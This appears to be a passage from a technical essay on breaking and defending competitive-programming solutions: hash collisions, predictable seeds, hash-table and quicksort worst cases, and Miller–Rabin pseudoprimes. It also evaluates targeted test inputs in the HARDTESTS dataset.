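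Large random tests can therefore catch this error. The strings need no special structure, and the test author doesn't have to know the base or even expect anyone to use hashing. But with 1,000 strings there are about 500,000 pairs and only a one in 2,000 chance of a collision, so tiny inputs, which are very good at exposing greedy mistakes, are almost useless here.

Random tests of any practical size won't expose the weakness of arithmetic modulo 2^64. With 2^64 possible hash values, a set of 200,000 random strings has about a one in a billion chance of containing a collision, and is even less likely to contain a long Thue–Morse string. This explains how tril0713's program could pass 15,000 random tests and then fail immediately on a Thue–Morse string.

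A hacker who knows the base and the modulus can also search for a collision in advance. He generates random strings and stores their hashes until two match, which usually takes tens of thousands of strings. According to dacin21, six letters per string are enough for a modulus of 10^9 + 7. The input needs only the two matching strings, so this works even on problems that allow very few strings.

A larger modulus makes the search harder because the number of strings needed grows with the square root of the modulus. For a modulus near 2^61, the hacker would need almost two billion strings. Double hashing has a similar effect. The program computes two hashes with different moduli and treats strings as equal only if both match. Two primes near 10^9 give about 10^18 possible pairs of hash values, and dacin21 estimated that a direct search would need more than 9 GB of memory.

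Another method, which dacin21 credits to another user, ifsmirnov, takes less computation. The hacker first finds two strings, S and T, that collide under the first hash, and uses them as building blocks. Any two strings made from the same total number of blocks, such as SSTS and TTST, then also collide under the first hash. The hacker searches these strings for a pair that also collides under the second hash. About 17 blocks give enough combinations, so if S and T have six letters each, the resulting strings are only around 100 letters long.

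This also breaks the popular shortcut of using 2^64 as a second modulus alongside a prime, which someone advised larush usually suffices. If the prime and its base are fixed, a hacker can find strings S and T that collide under them and arrange the two in a Thue–Morse pattern of 1,024 blocks. The resulting strings have 6,144 letters and collide under both hashes.

### Lattice reduction

With a known base and modulus, a hacker can calculate a collision instead of waiting for one to turn up. Write dⱼ for the difference between the letters of two strings at position j. The strings collide exactly when

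d₀ + d₁b + d₂b² + … + dₙ₋₁bⁿ⁻¹ is a multiple of M.

With 26 letters, every dⱼ must lie between −25 and 25, and at least one must be nonzero. The hard part is keeping the numbers small, since solutions with large numbers are easy to write down.

Take base 31, modulus 1009 and strings of three letters. Three solutions are obvious:

- (1009, 0, 0), because 1009 is a multiple of itself
- (−31, 1, 0), because −31 + 31 = 0
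- (−961, 0, 1), because −961 + 31² = 0

Adding two solutions always gives another solution. The first and third add up to (48, 0, 1), and adding (−31, 1, 0) to that gives (17, 1, 1), whose entries are all small enough to be differences between letters. R is 17 and B is 1, so RBB gives 17 + 31 + 961 = 1009, which leaves remainder 0. AAA also leaves remainder 0, so the two strings collide.

The solutions form a lattice, and lattice reduction combines them systematically to find short ones. An algorithm such as LLL (Lenstra, Lenstra and Lovász) repeatedly subtracts multiples of one solution from another until the solutions are short. It may not find the shortest one, but a hacker only needs one that fits the alphabet. According to *Analysis of polynomial hashing* (purplesyringa, 2022), the strings need about 15 letters for a modulus near 10^9 and about 30 for one near 10^18.

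The method extends easily to several hashes. Sugar_fan, who released a hacking tool based on it in 2024, arranges the numbers in a matrix. Each row holds a list of letter differences, preceded by its hash under each pair of modulus and base. Extra rows let the algorithm subtract multiples of each modulus. Sugar_fan multiplies the hashes by a large constant, so any row with a nonzero hash is very long. The algorithm searches for short rows, so it tends to find rows in which all the hashes are zero.

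A second hash adds one column and one row to this matrix. purplesyringa broke ten prime moduli near 10^9 at once with strings of 90 letters, in less than two seconds on a fairly slow laptop. Ten such hashes have about 10^90 possible combinations of values, so a birthday search would need around 10^45 strings. Double hashing with fixed constants adds almost no protection against a hacker who can read the constants, but it still protects well against accidental collisions. With 200,000 random strings, the chance of a collision is about two in a hundred million.

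Small alphabets are harder to attack this way. purplesyringa found it "incredibly difficult" to generate collisions with an alphabet of fewer than eight letters, since the differences between the two strings' letters then have to be very small. For strings of only As and Bs, dacin21 describes another method, which sorts the remainders of 1, b, b² and so on modulo M and subtracts neighbours from each other. The results are much smaller than the original numbers, and repeating the process eventually gives zero. Each power of b then has a coefficient of 1, −1 or 0, and these are the possible differences between As and Bs. By keeping many candidates at each step, dacin21 found collisions between 128-letter strings for the modulus 2^61 − 1 in about 0.4 seconds.

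Sugar_fan's tool lets people use the lattice attack without knowing the mathematics behind it. It runs in a web browser, and the user types in the moduli and bases from the target program. One commenter asked Sugar_fan to delete it. Another pointed out that many programs give the highest power of the base to the first letter, in which case the hacker has to reverse the strings. *CodeHacker* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses the same construction in an automated hacking system, although only about 0.4% of the submissions it attacked required it.

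The hacker still has to build a valid input in which the collision changes the answer. If the task is to count distinct strings, the two colliding strings are enough, because the program prints 1 instead of 2. If the task is to find a pattern in a text, one string can be the pattern and the other part of the text.

### Defences

The attacks on a prime modulus that hackers build by reading the program's code all require knowing the base. A program can prevent them by choosing the base at random each time it runs, after the hacker has submitted the input.

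This protection can be proved when the modulus M is prime. For two different strings of length n, the difference between their hashes is a polynomial in the base b of degree at most n − 1. Modulo M, it has at most n − 1 roots, so at most n − 1 of the M possible bases make the strings collide. Because the hacker can choose the strings but not the base, the chance of a collision is at most (n − 1)/M. The proof fails for 2^64, which is not prime. Modulo 2^64, the Thue–Morse difference has degree 1,023 but is zero for every odd base.

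For two strings of 100,000 letters and a modulus of 10^9 + 7, the bound on the chance of a collision is about one in 10,000. This is fine for a single comparison, but it guarantees nothing for 20 billion comparisons, where about 20 collisions are likely. A random base therefore doesn't make up for a small modulus.

With the prime 2^61 − 1, which is about 2.3 × 10^18, the bound for one pair is about 4.3 × 10^(−14). If a program compares 200,000 different pieces of 100,000 letters with one another, the chance of any collision is at most

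20 billion × 4.3 × 10^(−14) ≈ 0.0009

Even the worst possible input makes the program fail in fewer than one in a thousand runs. For ordinary inputs, the chance of failure is closer to one in a hundred million.

| Hash | Thue–Morse string | 200,000 distinct strings compared with one another | Collision calculated from the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modulo 2^64, random odd base | Fails | Holds, if they are random | Fails |
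| One prime near 10^9, fixed base | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| One prime near 10^9, random base | Holds | Fails | Holds |
| Two primes near 10^9, fixed bases | Holds | Holds, if they are random | Fails |
| 2^61 − 1, fixed base | Holds | Holds, if they are random | Fails |
| 2^61 − 1, random base | Holds | Holds | Holds |

The larger modulus makes the program slightly harder to write, because the product of two hashes can have up to 122 bits. USACO Guide's *String Hashing*, a lesson on a site that trains students for the USA Computing Olympiad (USACO), recommends 128-bit integers for this. The remainder is quick to compute because 2^61 leaves remainder 1, so a program can split the product after its lowest 61 bits and add the two parts. dacin21 measured a slowdown of only about 5% compared with a hash that uses a 30-bit modulus.

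The base also has to be unpredictable. One commenter pointed larush to an accepted program that used three moduli and four bases and shuffled the bases at random. Another commenter objected that four constants have only 24 possible orders. A hacker might not even have to treat those orders separately, because a single lattice collision covering all 12 combinations of modulus and base would defeat every shuffle.

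The choice of prime matters less. purplesyringa calls 10^9 + 9 a bad modulus because the powers of some bases repeat too soon. The worst base below 100 is 86, whose powers repeat after 748,503 steps. With that base, two strings made only of As (with A numbered 1, not 0) collide if their lengths differ by 748,503. This flaw can't affect a problem whose strings have at most 200,000 letters, where a fixed base is a much bigger risk.

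### Whether fixed constants are a mistake

Sugar_fan describes programs with fixed moduli and bases as using hashing incorrectly. CP-Algorithms is more relaxed, and says that in most tasks a contestant can safely ignore the possibility of a collision. In a thread on the USACO Guide forum, *Are there test cases in USACO designed to hack algorithms requiring arbitrary variables?*, a student asked whether it was all right to pick a large base and modulus and keep them. The reply was that it sounded okay, because USACO has never tried to hack a particular hashing scheme. (The student then reported that one such choice had failed on an actual problem. The modulus was 2^61 − 1, so the multiplication may simply have overflowed.)

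A contest program is normally expected to answer every valid input correctly. A program that hashes with fixed constants is wrong by that standard because some valid inputs always make it fail, just as some do for a program that keeps a large total in 32 bits. A program with a random base and a large prime modulus can still fail on any given run, but nobody can choose an input that makes failure likely.

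Hackers on Codeforces see a program's code before they write a test, so they can target its fixed constants. Elsewhere, test authors usually write their tests before they see the programs, which is the best argument for fixed constants. If a contestant picks an unusual base and a large modulus, those tests can't be aimed at them, and the program is about as safe as one with a random base. purplesyringa also accepts fixed constants when the data is trusted or when a collision only slows the program. Java's built-in string hash uses base 31 modulo 2^32, but hash tables that rely on it still compare the strings themselves, so a collision doesn't produce a wrong answer.

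It is also weaker for common constants. Tutorials have popularized base 31 and the moduli 10^9 + 7 and 10^9 + 9, so a test author can prepare collisions for them without seeing anyone's program. Since purplesyringa needed only 90 letters for ten moduli, one short pair of strings could probably cover ten common choices. Guessing rarely works against an unusual base. A pair of 100,000-letter strings can collide for fewer than 100,000 of the roughly one billion bases modulo 10^9 + 7, so a test author who has to guess will miss at least 9,999 times in 10,000.

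Two programs that differ only in their hash base can get different verdicts. If a hack against the first is added to the tests, the first fails and the second still passes, although it is just as vulnerable. A hack against one unusual base is therefore of little use for testing other programs, much like an input aimed at a planted error. A Thue–Morse string breaks programs that hash modulo 2^64 with any odd base, and a large file of distinct strings breaks almost any program that relies on a single small modulus to tell them apart. Those two tests would be more useful in a reward dataset than a large collection of hacks against individual bases.

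## Defeating randomized solutions, hash tables and sorting routines

Random choices, such as a random hash base, protect a program only if the hacker can't predict them. A hacker who knows the code but not the choices can only look for the input on which the program fails most often, and a well-designed program may still fail on that input only once in a billion runs. If the choices are predictable, the hacker just needs to find one input on which they go wrong, and the program will fail on it every time.

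### Predicting the seed

Programs usually take their random numbers from a pseudorandom generator, which calculates a sequence from a starting value called the seed. The same seed always gives the same sequence, so a hacker who knows the seed can run the generator and see every random choice the program will make.

In Codeforces Round 507, in 2018, this cost many contestants their points on a problem about a hidden train. The program can ask whether the train is in a given range of stations, and it has 4,500 queries to find the exact one. Between queries the train moves by up to K stations, where K is at most 10. neal, a contestant who explained the hacks on the same day, describes the usual solution. It narrows the range to 60 stations and guesses one at random. If the guess misses, one more query narrows the range again. Each guess has at least a 1/60 chance of being right, and the program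 can make more than 2,000 of them, so the chance that they all miss is at most about

(59/60)^2000 ≈ 2.5 × 10^(−15)

This calculation assumes that the train's movements are independent of the guesses. Many programs called C++'s rand() without setting a seed, so they made the same guesses on every run. A hacker could record the guesses and write an input in which the train was never at the guessed station. With two stations and K = 1, he only had to put the train at the station the program wasn't about to query.

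Other contestants seeded the generator with time(NULL), which counts whole seconds. neal worked out an attack on these programs too, though he ran out of time to use it. The hacker assumes that the judge will run the program within the next ten seconds and calculates the ten sequences of guesses it could make. With 11 stations, at least one is free of all ten guesses at every step, and with K = 10 the train can always reach it. (His first version covered 29 seconds with 30 stations, until a commenter pointed out that the train could get trapped too far from a free station.)

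Such a test is useful for about ten seconds. If the judge runs it a day later, the program will almost certainly pass because the clock gives a different seed. A test against an unseeded generator keeps working, but only on programs that make the same random choices in the same order.

neal's remedy takes one line. The program seeds its generator from a clock too precise for anyone to guess its reading, or from the address of a newly allocated piece of memory. Some other sources of randomness turned out to be useless on Codeforces. C++'s random_device, which is meant to supply unpredictable numbers, gave the same ones on every run. So did the address of the program's main function, which a commenter had found to vary on most other judges.

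An unpredictable seed also makes it hard to repeat a failed run, which is why V--o_o--V disagreed with neal's advice. A compile-time switch can make runs repeatable on the programmer's own machine, but it takes three more lines of code.

Um_nik objected to such hacks after hackers had predicted many fixed seeds on an earlier problem, arguing that the programs contained no bug and that their results depended on whether a hacker happened to be in the room. He is right that the room mattered, but those programs always failed on some valid inputs, just as programs with fixed hash constants do.

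### A weakness that every seed shares

An unpredictable seed doesn't help if the generator's numbers are related in the same way whatever the seed. In one Codeforces problem, the task is to determine whether every value in part of a list appears an even number of times. A common solution gives each distinct value a random 64-bit number and combines the numbers with XOR, an operation in which two equal numbers cancel out. If every value appears an even number of times, the result is 0. Otherwise, it should almost never be 0.

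Now suppose the generator makes each number by XORing the ones two and three places earlier. The fourth number is then the XOR of the first and second, so the XOR of the first, second and fourth is 0 for every seed. A list containing each of those three values once would make the program give a wrong answer.

The 64-bit Mersenne Twister, which comes with C++, has a much longer relation of this kind. Its state has 19,937 bits, and every output bit is an XOR of some of them, so a fixed selection from its first 19,938 outputs always XORs to zero. In spring 2026 Sugar_fan calculated the selection and published a program that writes the test.

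Dividing each random number by 3 before using it destroys the relation and adds almost no overhead. Adding 1 instead is too small a change. One commenter recommended it and another explained why it was weak. Soon there was a test on which adding 1 fails more than 99% of the time.

### Hash tables

A standard library can be as predictable as a fixed seed. A hash table stores each key in one of many numbered buckets, chosen by a hash of the key. If the keys spread out evenly, the program finds any key in a step or two. If they all land in one bucket, it has to compare each new key with every key already there, so inserting n keys takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, or about 5 billion for 100,000 keys. The program would still print the right answer, but long after the time limit.

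Crosby and Wallach (2003), in *Denial of Service via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks*, used this weakness against network software. The attacker has to know the hash function, control the keys and get enough of them to the program. For one version of Perl, Crosby and Wallach found 46 eight-letter strings with the hash 0 and joined them in threes, which gave 46³ = 97,336 strings that all collide. Perl took almost two hours to store such a set, but two seconds to store strings that collide only in a different version.

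C++'s unordered_map is easier to attack. In the GCC compiler, as neal explains, a whole number is its own hash. Its bucket is the remainder when it is divided by the number of buckets, which is always a prime from a fixed list. Multiples of that prime all leave remainder 0, so they share a bucket.

The table starts small and moves to a prime about twice as large whenever it holds more keys than buckets. Multiples of a prime collide only while the table has that size, so 100,000 keys cost the full 5 billion comparisons only if the program has reserved the final size in advance. In one version of GCC that neal attacked, the table has 107,897 buckets from the 53,202nd key to the 107,897th. Multiples of 107,897 therefore cost about

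(107,897² − 53,201²)/2 ≈ 4.4 billion comparisons

Many problems limit key values to a billion, which makes the attack harder. Against a newer GCC, djm03178 used multiples of 172,933, but only 5,782 of them are below a billion, too few to make the table grow to 172,933 buckets. He switched to the smaller prime 20,753. A case with 48,185 multiples took about 1.3 seconds, and a limit of 200,000 keys per file allowed four such cases, for a total of 5.2 seconds. Then he noticed that the collisions stop once the table outgrows 20,753 buckets, so the later keys didn't help. Using only 20,753 keys per case let him fit nine cases into the file, which raised the total to 11.7 seconds.

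Whether a test like this works depends on the compiler version. djm03178 lists different primes for three versions of GCC, and programs run very fast on multiples of the wrong prime. A test copied to a judge that uses another version may therefore be large but harmless.

Adding a secret random number to every key does not stop the attack, because two keys that differ by a multiple of the prime still do so afterwards. neal recommends scrambling the sum with splitmix64, a short function that makes each bit of the result depend on the whole key. His program then stored 200,000 keys in about 0.03 seconds, about as long as an unprotected table takes on ordinary input, so the main drawback is about a dozen extra lines of code. A contestant can also use C++'s map, a balanced tree that has no such worst case but is usually slower.

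Tests can slow down a hash table even when its hash is secret. In GCC, clear() takes time proportional to the number of buckets, and clearing the table doesn't reduce that number. djm03178 inserted 200,000 keys and then called clear() 100,000 times, which took almost six seconds. One large case followed by thousands of tiny ones can therefore make a program too slow if it reuses the same table. This happened to a commenter's friend who was using neal's hash.

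Python began to randomize its hashes in 2012 to prevent denial-of-service attacks, according to UT Austin's *Problem Set 11*, but integers still have the same hash in every run. The hash of a non-negative integer is its remainder after division by 2^61 − 1, or by 2^31 − 1 in 32-bit versions. user14767553 suggests using multiples of these divisors as keys. For 64-bit Python the keys must be very large, since only four positive multiples of 2^61 − 1 fit in a signed 64-bit integer.

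For ordinary keys, he exploits the fact that when a slot in the table is full, Python tries other slots in an order that depends only on the key's hash. He builds the input one key at a time. At each step he generates several random candidates, simulates how many slots Python would try for each, and keeps the one that needs the most. The rest of the input repeats the last key, so Python goes through the same long sequence of full slots for every repeat. A single shuffle of the keys before insertion breaks up these sequences.

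### Sorting routines

Quicksort picks one item, the pivot, splits the rest into smaller and larger items, and sorts each part the same way. If the pivots are close to the median, sorting 100,000 numbers takes around two million comparisons. If every pivot is the smallest item left, it takes about 5 billion.

McIlroy (1999), in *A Killer Adversary for Quicksort*, showed how to construct a bad input without studying the code. The C library's sort relies on a function written by the caller to decide which of two items is smaller. McIlroy wrote one that makes up the answers as the sort runs:

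- At the start, no item has a value.
- When the sort compares two items without values, the function gives one of them the next value up, starting from 0.
- An item with a value always counts as smaller than an item without one.
- If one of the two items looks like the pivot because it also took part in a recent comparison, that item gets the value.

The pivot therefore gets a value almost immediately and is smaller than nearly everything else, so each split removes only one or two items. This forced the sort in Digital Unix, an operating system of the time, to make n²/4 comparisons, or 2.5 billion for 100,000 items. Using the median of three items as the pivot, a common precaution, didn't help because the function gave values to two of the three.

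McIlroy's method works even against quicksort with random pivots, because it can react to each pivot after the program picks it. OpenBSD's *antiqsort.c*, a test program based on McIlroy's paper, records 8,388,649 comparisons for 4,096 items with random pivots. Heapsort, which has no quadratic worst case, needed 48,233.

A contest hacker has to submit the finished array before the program runs. If the sort is deterministic, he can still run McIlroy's function once on his own machine and save the values it assigned, as the blog post *quicksort killer* does for the sort in C#. If the pivots are random, the saved array is slow only for the choices made in that run. A mailing-list discussion, *Worst-case performance of quickSort / getPivot*, points out that reusing the seed reproduces the slow run.

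Java's Arrays.sort was a good target because it used a deterministic quicksort for primitive numbers. dalex published a generator of arrays that it sorted slowly, but warned users to check each array because those of some sizes were easy to sort. MZuenni hacked programs this way in a Division 3 round in December 2018, then explained the attack in *Problem* (2018) to the contestants who had lost points.

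A small difference between two programs can make the array harmless. __declspec broke one Java program but failed against another that seemed just as vulnerable. A commenter later found that the second program stored its n numbers in an array with n + 1 places, so Java was sorting an extra zero. The hack would have worked with an array generated for n + 1 numbers and the first number removed.

Java 14's revised sorting routine switches to heapsort if the splitting goes too deep, according to OpenJDK's *Dual-pivot quicksort improvements* (2019). Introsort, the method behind C++'s usual sort, does the same, and it needed only 151,580 comparisons in OpenBSD's test. Checking the depth adds very little work.

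Contestants still submit programs in older versions of Java. In February 2025 macaquedev asked why a simple pattern had failed to slow down one of these programs. The person who replied had a working generator from a contest where someone had just used it against many programs. Shuffling the array before sorting prevents the attack and takes one extra pass. Collections.sort, which uses merge sort, is also safe but slower. A commenter under __declspec's post recommended radix sort for large arrays, but warned that it takes at least 65,536 steps however short the array is. A file with 10,000 tiny cases would therefore take about 655 million steps.

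### A composite number that passes as prime

The Miller–Rabin test quickly checks whether a large odd number n is prime. The program writes n − 1 as 2^e × d, where d is odd, and picks a base a. If n is prime and doesn't divide a, then either a^d leaves remainder 1 when divided by n, or one of a^d, a^(2d), a^(4d) and so on up to a^(2^(e−1)d) leaves remainder n − 1. If n doesn't divide a and neither condition holds, n is composite. Some composite numbers pass the test for some bases, so programs try several.

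A hacker can defeat a primality test that tries only the bases 2, 3, 5 and 7 by submitting 3,215,031,751. This number is composite (151 × 751 × 28,351) but passes for all four bases. PrimePages' *3215031751* (2004) says that it is the only such number below 25 billion, so random tests would almost never contain it.

For this n, n − 1 is twice an odd number d, so the program only checks whether a^d leaves remainder 1 or n − 1. Dividing a^d by any of n's three prime factors leaves remainder 1 or −1, unless the factor divides a. The number passes if all three remainders have the same sign, as they do for bases 2, 3, 5 and 7. For a random base, the eight combinations of signs are equally likely, so the signs agree about a quarter of the time. No larger composite number passes for more than a quarter of bases. According to MathWorld, a composite number therefore passes the test for k random bases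 with probability at most 4^(−k), which is less than one in a trillion for 20 bases.

Random bases aren't necessary for small numbers. According to PrimePages' *strong probable prime*, the bases 2, 7 and 61 give the right answer for every n below 4,759,123,141, a range that includes all 32-bit integers. A hacker who knows these fixed bases still can't break the test, because no input in that range makes it fail. Testing three bases is also faster than testing 20 random ones.

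Cryptographic libraries have been open to both kinds of attacker. In *Prime and Prejudice*, Albrecht, Massimo and colleagues (2018) found that GNU GMP, an arithmetic library, always started its random number generator in the same state, so they could build a 1,024-bit composite number that passed 15 rounds of its primality test every time. OpenSSL used unpredictable bases, but it chose the number of rounds on the assumption that the numbers being tested were also random. Its documented failure rate was below 2^(−80), but Albrecht and colleagues constructed composite numbers that passed one time in 16.

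### Repeating the worst input

Even if a program is properly seeded and has no such flaws, a test author can still find the input on which it is most likely to fail and use that input in many tests. If the program fails on that input with probability p and uses fresh random numbers in each of k tests, it passes all of them with probability (1 − p)^k. With p = 1% and k = 100, that is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

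| Chance of failure on each repeat | 100 repeats | 10,000 repeats | 1,000,000 repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Passes 37% of the time | Almost never passes | Almost never passes |
| 0.01% | 99% | 37% | Almost never passes |
| One in a million | 99.99% | 99% | 37% |

One file can contain many repeats. If a problem allows 10,000 small cases per file, 100 files give a million repeats. A failure rate that looks negligible for one case can then be too high for the whole test set.

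The usual defence is to repeat the random step. USACO Guide's solution to the Codeforces problem Ghd, which asks for the largest number that divides at least half of a list, does this. A randomly chosen element is a multiple of the answer at least half the time. The program picks an element, finds its largest divisor that divides enough of the list, then repeats with another element. After 15 rounds the chance that it has missed the answer is at most 1/2^15, so it passes 50 tests with a probability of at least 99.8%. Each extra round halves the failure rate but takes as long as the one before.

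This works because the program can compare its attempts and keep the best. If it can't check which of two answers is right, it may need a majority vote or a different method.

A hacker can also submit the same input repeatedly. If the target fails on it 1% of the time, 69 attempts give an even chance of at least one success. In a comment on MikeMirzayanov's announcement of uphacks, one user proposed blocking people for an hour after ten failed attempts, since some randomized programs will eventually fail if run on 1,000 random tests. Mirzayanov replied that the site would add limits later if needed. A hack that succeeds this way is a poor addition to the tests, because the same program will pass it 99 times out of 100.

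### Verdicts that change between runs

A properly seeded randomized program makes different choices on each run, so its verdict can change with the same code and tests. A commenter under neal's post about the train had a program that failed the system tests and then passed them in practice mode. The program had a bug in its binary search. If a query happened to cover only the train's station, the program had already won, but it kept going and lost. With two stations left, this happened about half the time.

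A randomized program can exploit a judge that reruns failed tests and accepts any later success. A user's post, *Using CF's Feature to pass CF1705F in practise*, shows how. Codeforces runs a test up to three times if a program exceeds the time limit, which is reasonable when the machine may have been busy. The user's program had a 1/3 chance of needing too many queries on each test. Whenever it did, it went into an endless loop, so the judge recorded a timeout instead of a wrong answer and ran the test again. This cut the chance of failure to 1/27 per test and gave the program about a one in ten chance of passing everything. Those figures imply around 60 tests, so without the extra runs its chance would have been less than one in ten billion.

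A judge should therefore treat timeouts and wrong answers separately. After a wrong answer, the only open question is how often the program fails, which the judge can estimate by running it on that test ten more times with new seeds. A program that uses a wrong greedy rule, or a fixed seed that the test's author predicted, will fail all ten runs. A program that fails 1% of the time has about a 90% chance of passing all ten.

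Programs that pass also need more than one run. If a program fails a test half the time, one run will miss the error half the time, but five runs will miss it only 3% of the time. Running every program five times takes five times as much compute, so it makes sense to save repeated runs for problems where randomized solutions are common. The judge can then reject any program whose failure rate on a test exceeds a preset limit, which also makes the verdict less noisy if it is used as a training reward.

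A judge can get stable verdicts with fewer resources by giving every program the same clock reading and memory addresses in each run. It then tests each program with only one sequence of random choices, which may be a lucky one, and anyone who learns the settings can predict the seed of every program it runs.

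## Measuring what targeted tests catch that random tests miss

Even a judge that gives the same verdict on every run accepts a wrong program if none of its tests triggers the error. Random tests trigger the error more often when failing inputs are more common.

Let q be the share of a generator's inputs on which a program fails. As with repeated runs of a randomized program, N independent tests all miss the error with probability (1 − q)^N. The chance that they find it is therefore

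1 − (1 − q)^N

Suppose each random test has probability q of exposing an error. If q is 1%, 50 tests find the error about 39% of the time and 300 tests find it 95% of the time. If q is one in a million, 15,000 tests have only a 1.5% chance of finding it, and a 95% chance takes about 3 million tests. In general, a 95% chance takes about 3/q tests.

By the same rule, if a program passes N random tests, a tester can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than 3/N of the generator's inputs. After 15,000 passes, it could still fail on one input in 5,000.

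A pool of wrong programs usually contains both common and rare errors. Suppose that 50 of 100 wrong programs fail on half of all random inputs, 30 fail on 1%, and 20 fail on one in a million. The table shows the average number of these programs that random tests catch.

| Random tests | Of the 50 | Of the 30 | Of the 20 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 0.3 | 0 | 25 |
| 10 | 50 | 3 | 0 | 53 |
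| 50 | 50 | 12 | 0 | 62 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 30 | 0 | 80 |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 30 | 13 | 93 |

The number of faulty programs caught by random tests rises quickly at first, then almost stops rising. Going from 1,000 random tests to 10,000 would catch another 0.2 programs on average. Targeted tests are most useful for the last 20 programs, because one well-built input can expose an error that a million random ones might miss.

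### Trees that are never deep enough

For some errors, q is so small that no practical number of random tests would help. *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tree whose edges have lengths, where the task is to add up the distances from every vertex to the root. A fast program works down from the root and gets each vertex's distance by adding the length of one edge to its parent's distance. A slow program walks from each vertex all the way up to the root.

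The slow program's running time on a tree with 100,000 vertices depends on the tree's shape. If a generator attaches each new vertex to a random earlier one, the average vertex is only about 11 edges from the root, and the program takes about a million steps. If each vertex is attached to the previous one, forming a chain, the program takes about 5 billion steps.

The chance that the generator produces a chain is one in 99,999 factorial, a number with more than 456,000 digits. A tree that isn't a perfect chain could also make the program run out of time, but only if it were at least a hundred times deeper than usual.

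A different generator would catch the program immediately. If each vertex's parent is chosen at random from the five vertices before it, the average depth is about 17,000 and the slow program needs around 1.7 billion steps. So q, and any claim that random tests miss this error, depends on the generator as well as the program, as it did for the intervals whose endpoints had to coincide.

### Hashes that pass a million tests

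Similarly, tril0713's hash program passed 15,000 random tests but failed at once on a Thue–Morse string. If each test compared 100,000 pairs of random strings modulo 2^64, the chance q that one test exposes the error would be about 5 × 10^(−15), and a 95% chance of finding it would require more than 500 trillion random tests.

MuhammadSawalhy had the same experience on a larger scale. The judge rejected his hash program during Codeforces Round 934, but he couldn't find a failing input in a million random tests. He had believed a few hundred were enough. By the rule above, a million passes only show that q is probably below three in a million.

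His mistake was in the modulus. He had meant to follow USACO Guide and use 2^61 − 1, but the compiler he needed wasn't available, and his program used 2^30 − 1 instead. A commenter pointed out that this number isn't prime. It equals 3 × 3 × 7 × 11 × 31 × 151 × 331, and because of these small factors, the powers of any base repeat after at most 1,650 steps. Swapping two letters 1,650 places apart therefore leaves the hash unchanged for any base, unless one of the letters is at the very edge of the string. Using several random bases, as he did, doesn't prevent this.

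A string shorter than 1,651 letters can't contain such a pair. People who compare a program with brute force usually use short strings, so his million tests may have been unable to trigger this weakness.

A commenter on his post compared weak hashes to a solution that works only on shallow trees and that nobody gives credit for.

### Adding hacking inputs to a test set

These examples show that targeted tests can catch errors that random tests miss, but not how common such errors are. He and colleagues provide some evidence on that. They built a dataset called HARDTESTS, which contains tests for 26,600 programming problems, with an average of 39 per problem. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, wrote four kinds of input:

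- **Small inputs.** The model writes ten inputs directly, similar in size to the examples in the problem statement.
- **Random inputs.** It writes a generator that respects the limits in the statement, and the generator runs 20 times.
- **Random inputs for each type of answer.** If a problem has answers such as "Yes" and "No", the model writes a generator for each, and each one runs ten times. These replace the ordinary random inputs, which might nearly all have the answer "No" and so let through a program that always prints "No".
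- **Hacking inputs.** The model describes some flawed programs, works out when each would fail or run too slowly, and writes a generator for each situation. Each generator runs ten times.

A hacking input in this sense is a targeted test but not a hack, because the model writes it to break a hypothetical program. Under the model's instructions, an input does not count as a hacking input just because it is as large as possible.

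The model also writes a validator, which removes invalid inputs. Up to eight human-written programs then compute the expected outputs. For each problem, He and colleagues keep the tests only if two of these programs agree on more than 90% of the inputs.

One problem gives a row of up to 100,000 heights and asks for the most steps a person can take to the right without going up. A language model wrote a program that tries every starting position and walks until the next height is greater. The program is fast on random heights, where it makes fewer than two comparisons per start. GPT-4o, a different model, wrote three hacking generators, which produced falling, rising and alternating heights. The falling heights forced about 5 billion comparisons, which made the program too slow. The other two had no effect because each walk ends almost immediately.

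Random tests can catch some slow programs without a hacking input. For a problem that asks for the sum of the products of all pairs in a list, a model wrote a program that multiplied every pair. The random inputs caught it, though the small ones didn't, because its running time depends only on the length of the list.

To measure what each kind of input contributes, He et al. took 1,253 problems from Codeforces and AtCoder, a Japanese contest site, and had three language models write ten programs for each. They also took ten human submissions for each of 800 Codeforces problems. They compared the tests' verdicts with those of the original sites. The first three columns of numbers show precision, the share of passing programs that were correct.

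| Author of the programs | Small inputs only | Plus random inputs | Plus hacking inputs | Recall lost in the last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 42.4% | 64.7% | 79.2% | 0.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 53.1% | 73.2% | 81.5% | 0.8 points |
| GPT-4o | 80.9% | 91.2% | 93.2% | 0.4 points |
| People | 62.7% | 76.8% | 79.1% | 0.1 points |

Hacking inputs raised precision in every row with little loss of recall, the share of correct programs that pass. Random inputs raised precision more, but they were added first, so the hacking inputs could catch only the incorrect programs that random inputs had missed.

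Nearly three quarters of the 14.5-point gain for the 7B model, the smallest of the three, comes from the second-easiest of four difficulty levels, which are weighted equally in the averages. Precision at that level rose from 53.2% to 95.0%. All of that improvement was on Codeforces problems, where precision rose from 40.7% to 93.3%. Precision on AtCoder problems was already 97.6% and didn't improve.

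Precision also depends on how many of the programs are correct, which makes the rows hard to compare. A fairer measure is the share of wrong programs that passed the other inputs but failed a hacking input. For a fixed set of programs, the number of wrong ones that pass is proportional to

recall × (1 − precision) / precision

so the published figures are enough to calculate it.

| Author of the programs | Level 1 (easiest) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 and above |
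|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 4% | 94% | 30% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 20% | 81% | 35% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 6% | 28% | 31% |
| People | 20% | 10% | 13% | 13% |

At every difficulty level, the hacking inputs caught between a tenth and a fifth of the remaining wrong programs written by humans. Among GPT-4o's programs, they made little difference on easy problems but caught almost a third of the remaining wrong ones on the hardest problems. These shares seem a better guide to the inputs' value than the average gain of two points in precision.

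He and colleagues suggest that less skilled programmers more often write programs that are correct but too slow. Timeouts accounted for 30.0% of the models' wrong programs and 14.9% of the human ones. The two groups worked on different sets of problems, so skill may not be the only reason. The human programs were written in Python, a slow language, which should, if anything, have raised their share of timeouts.

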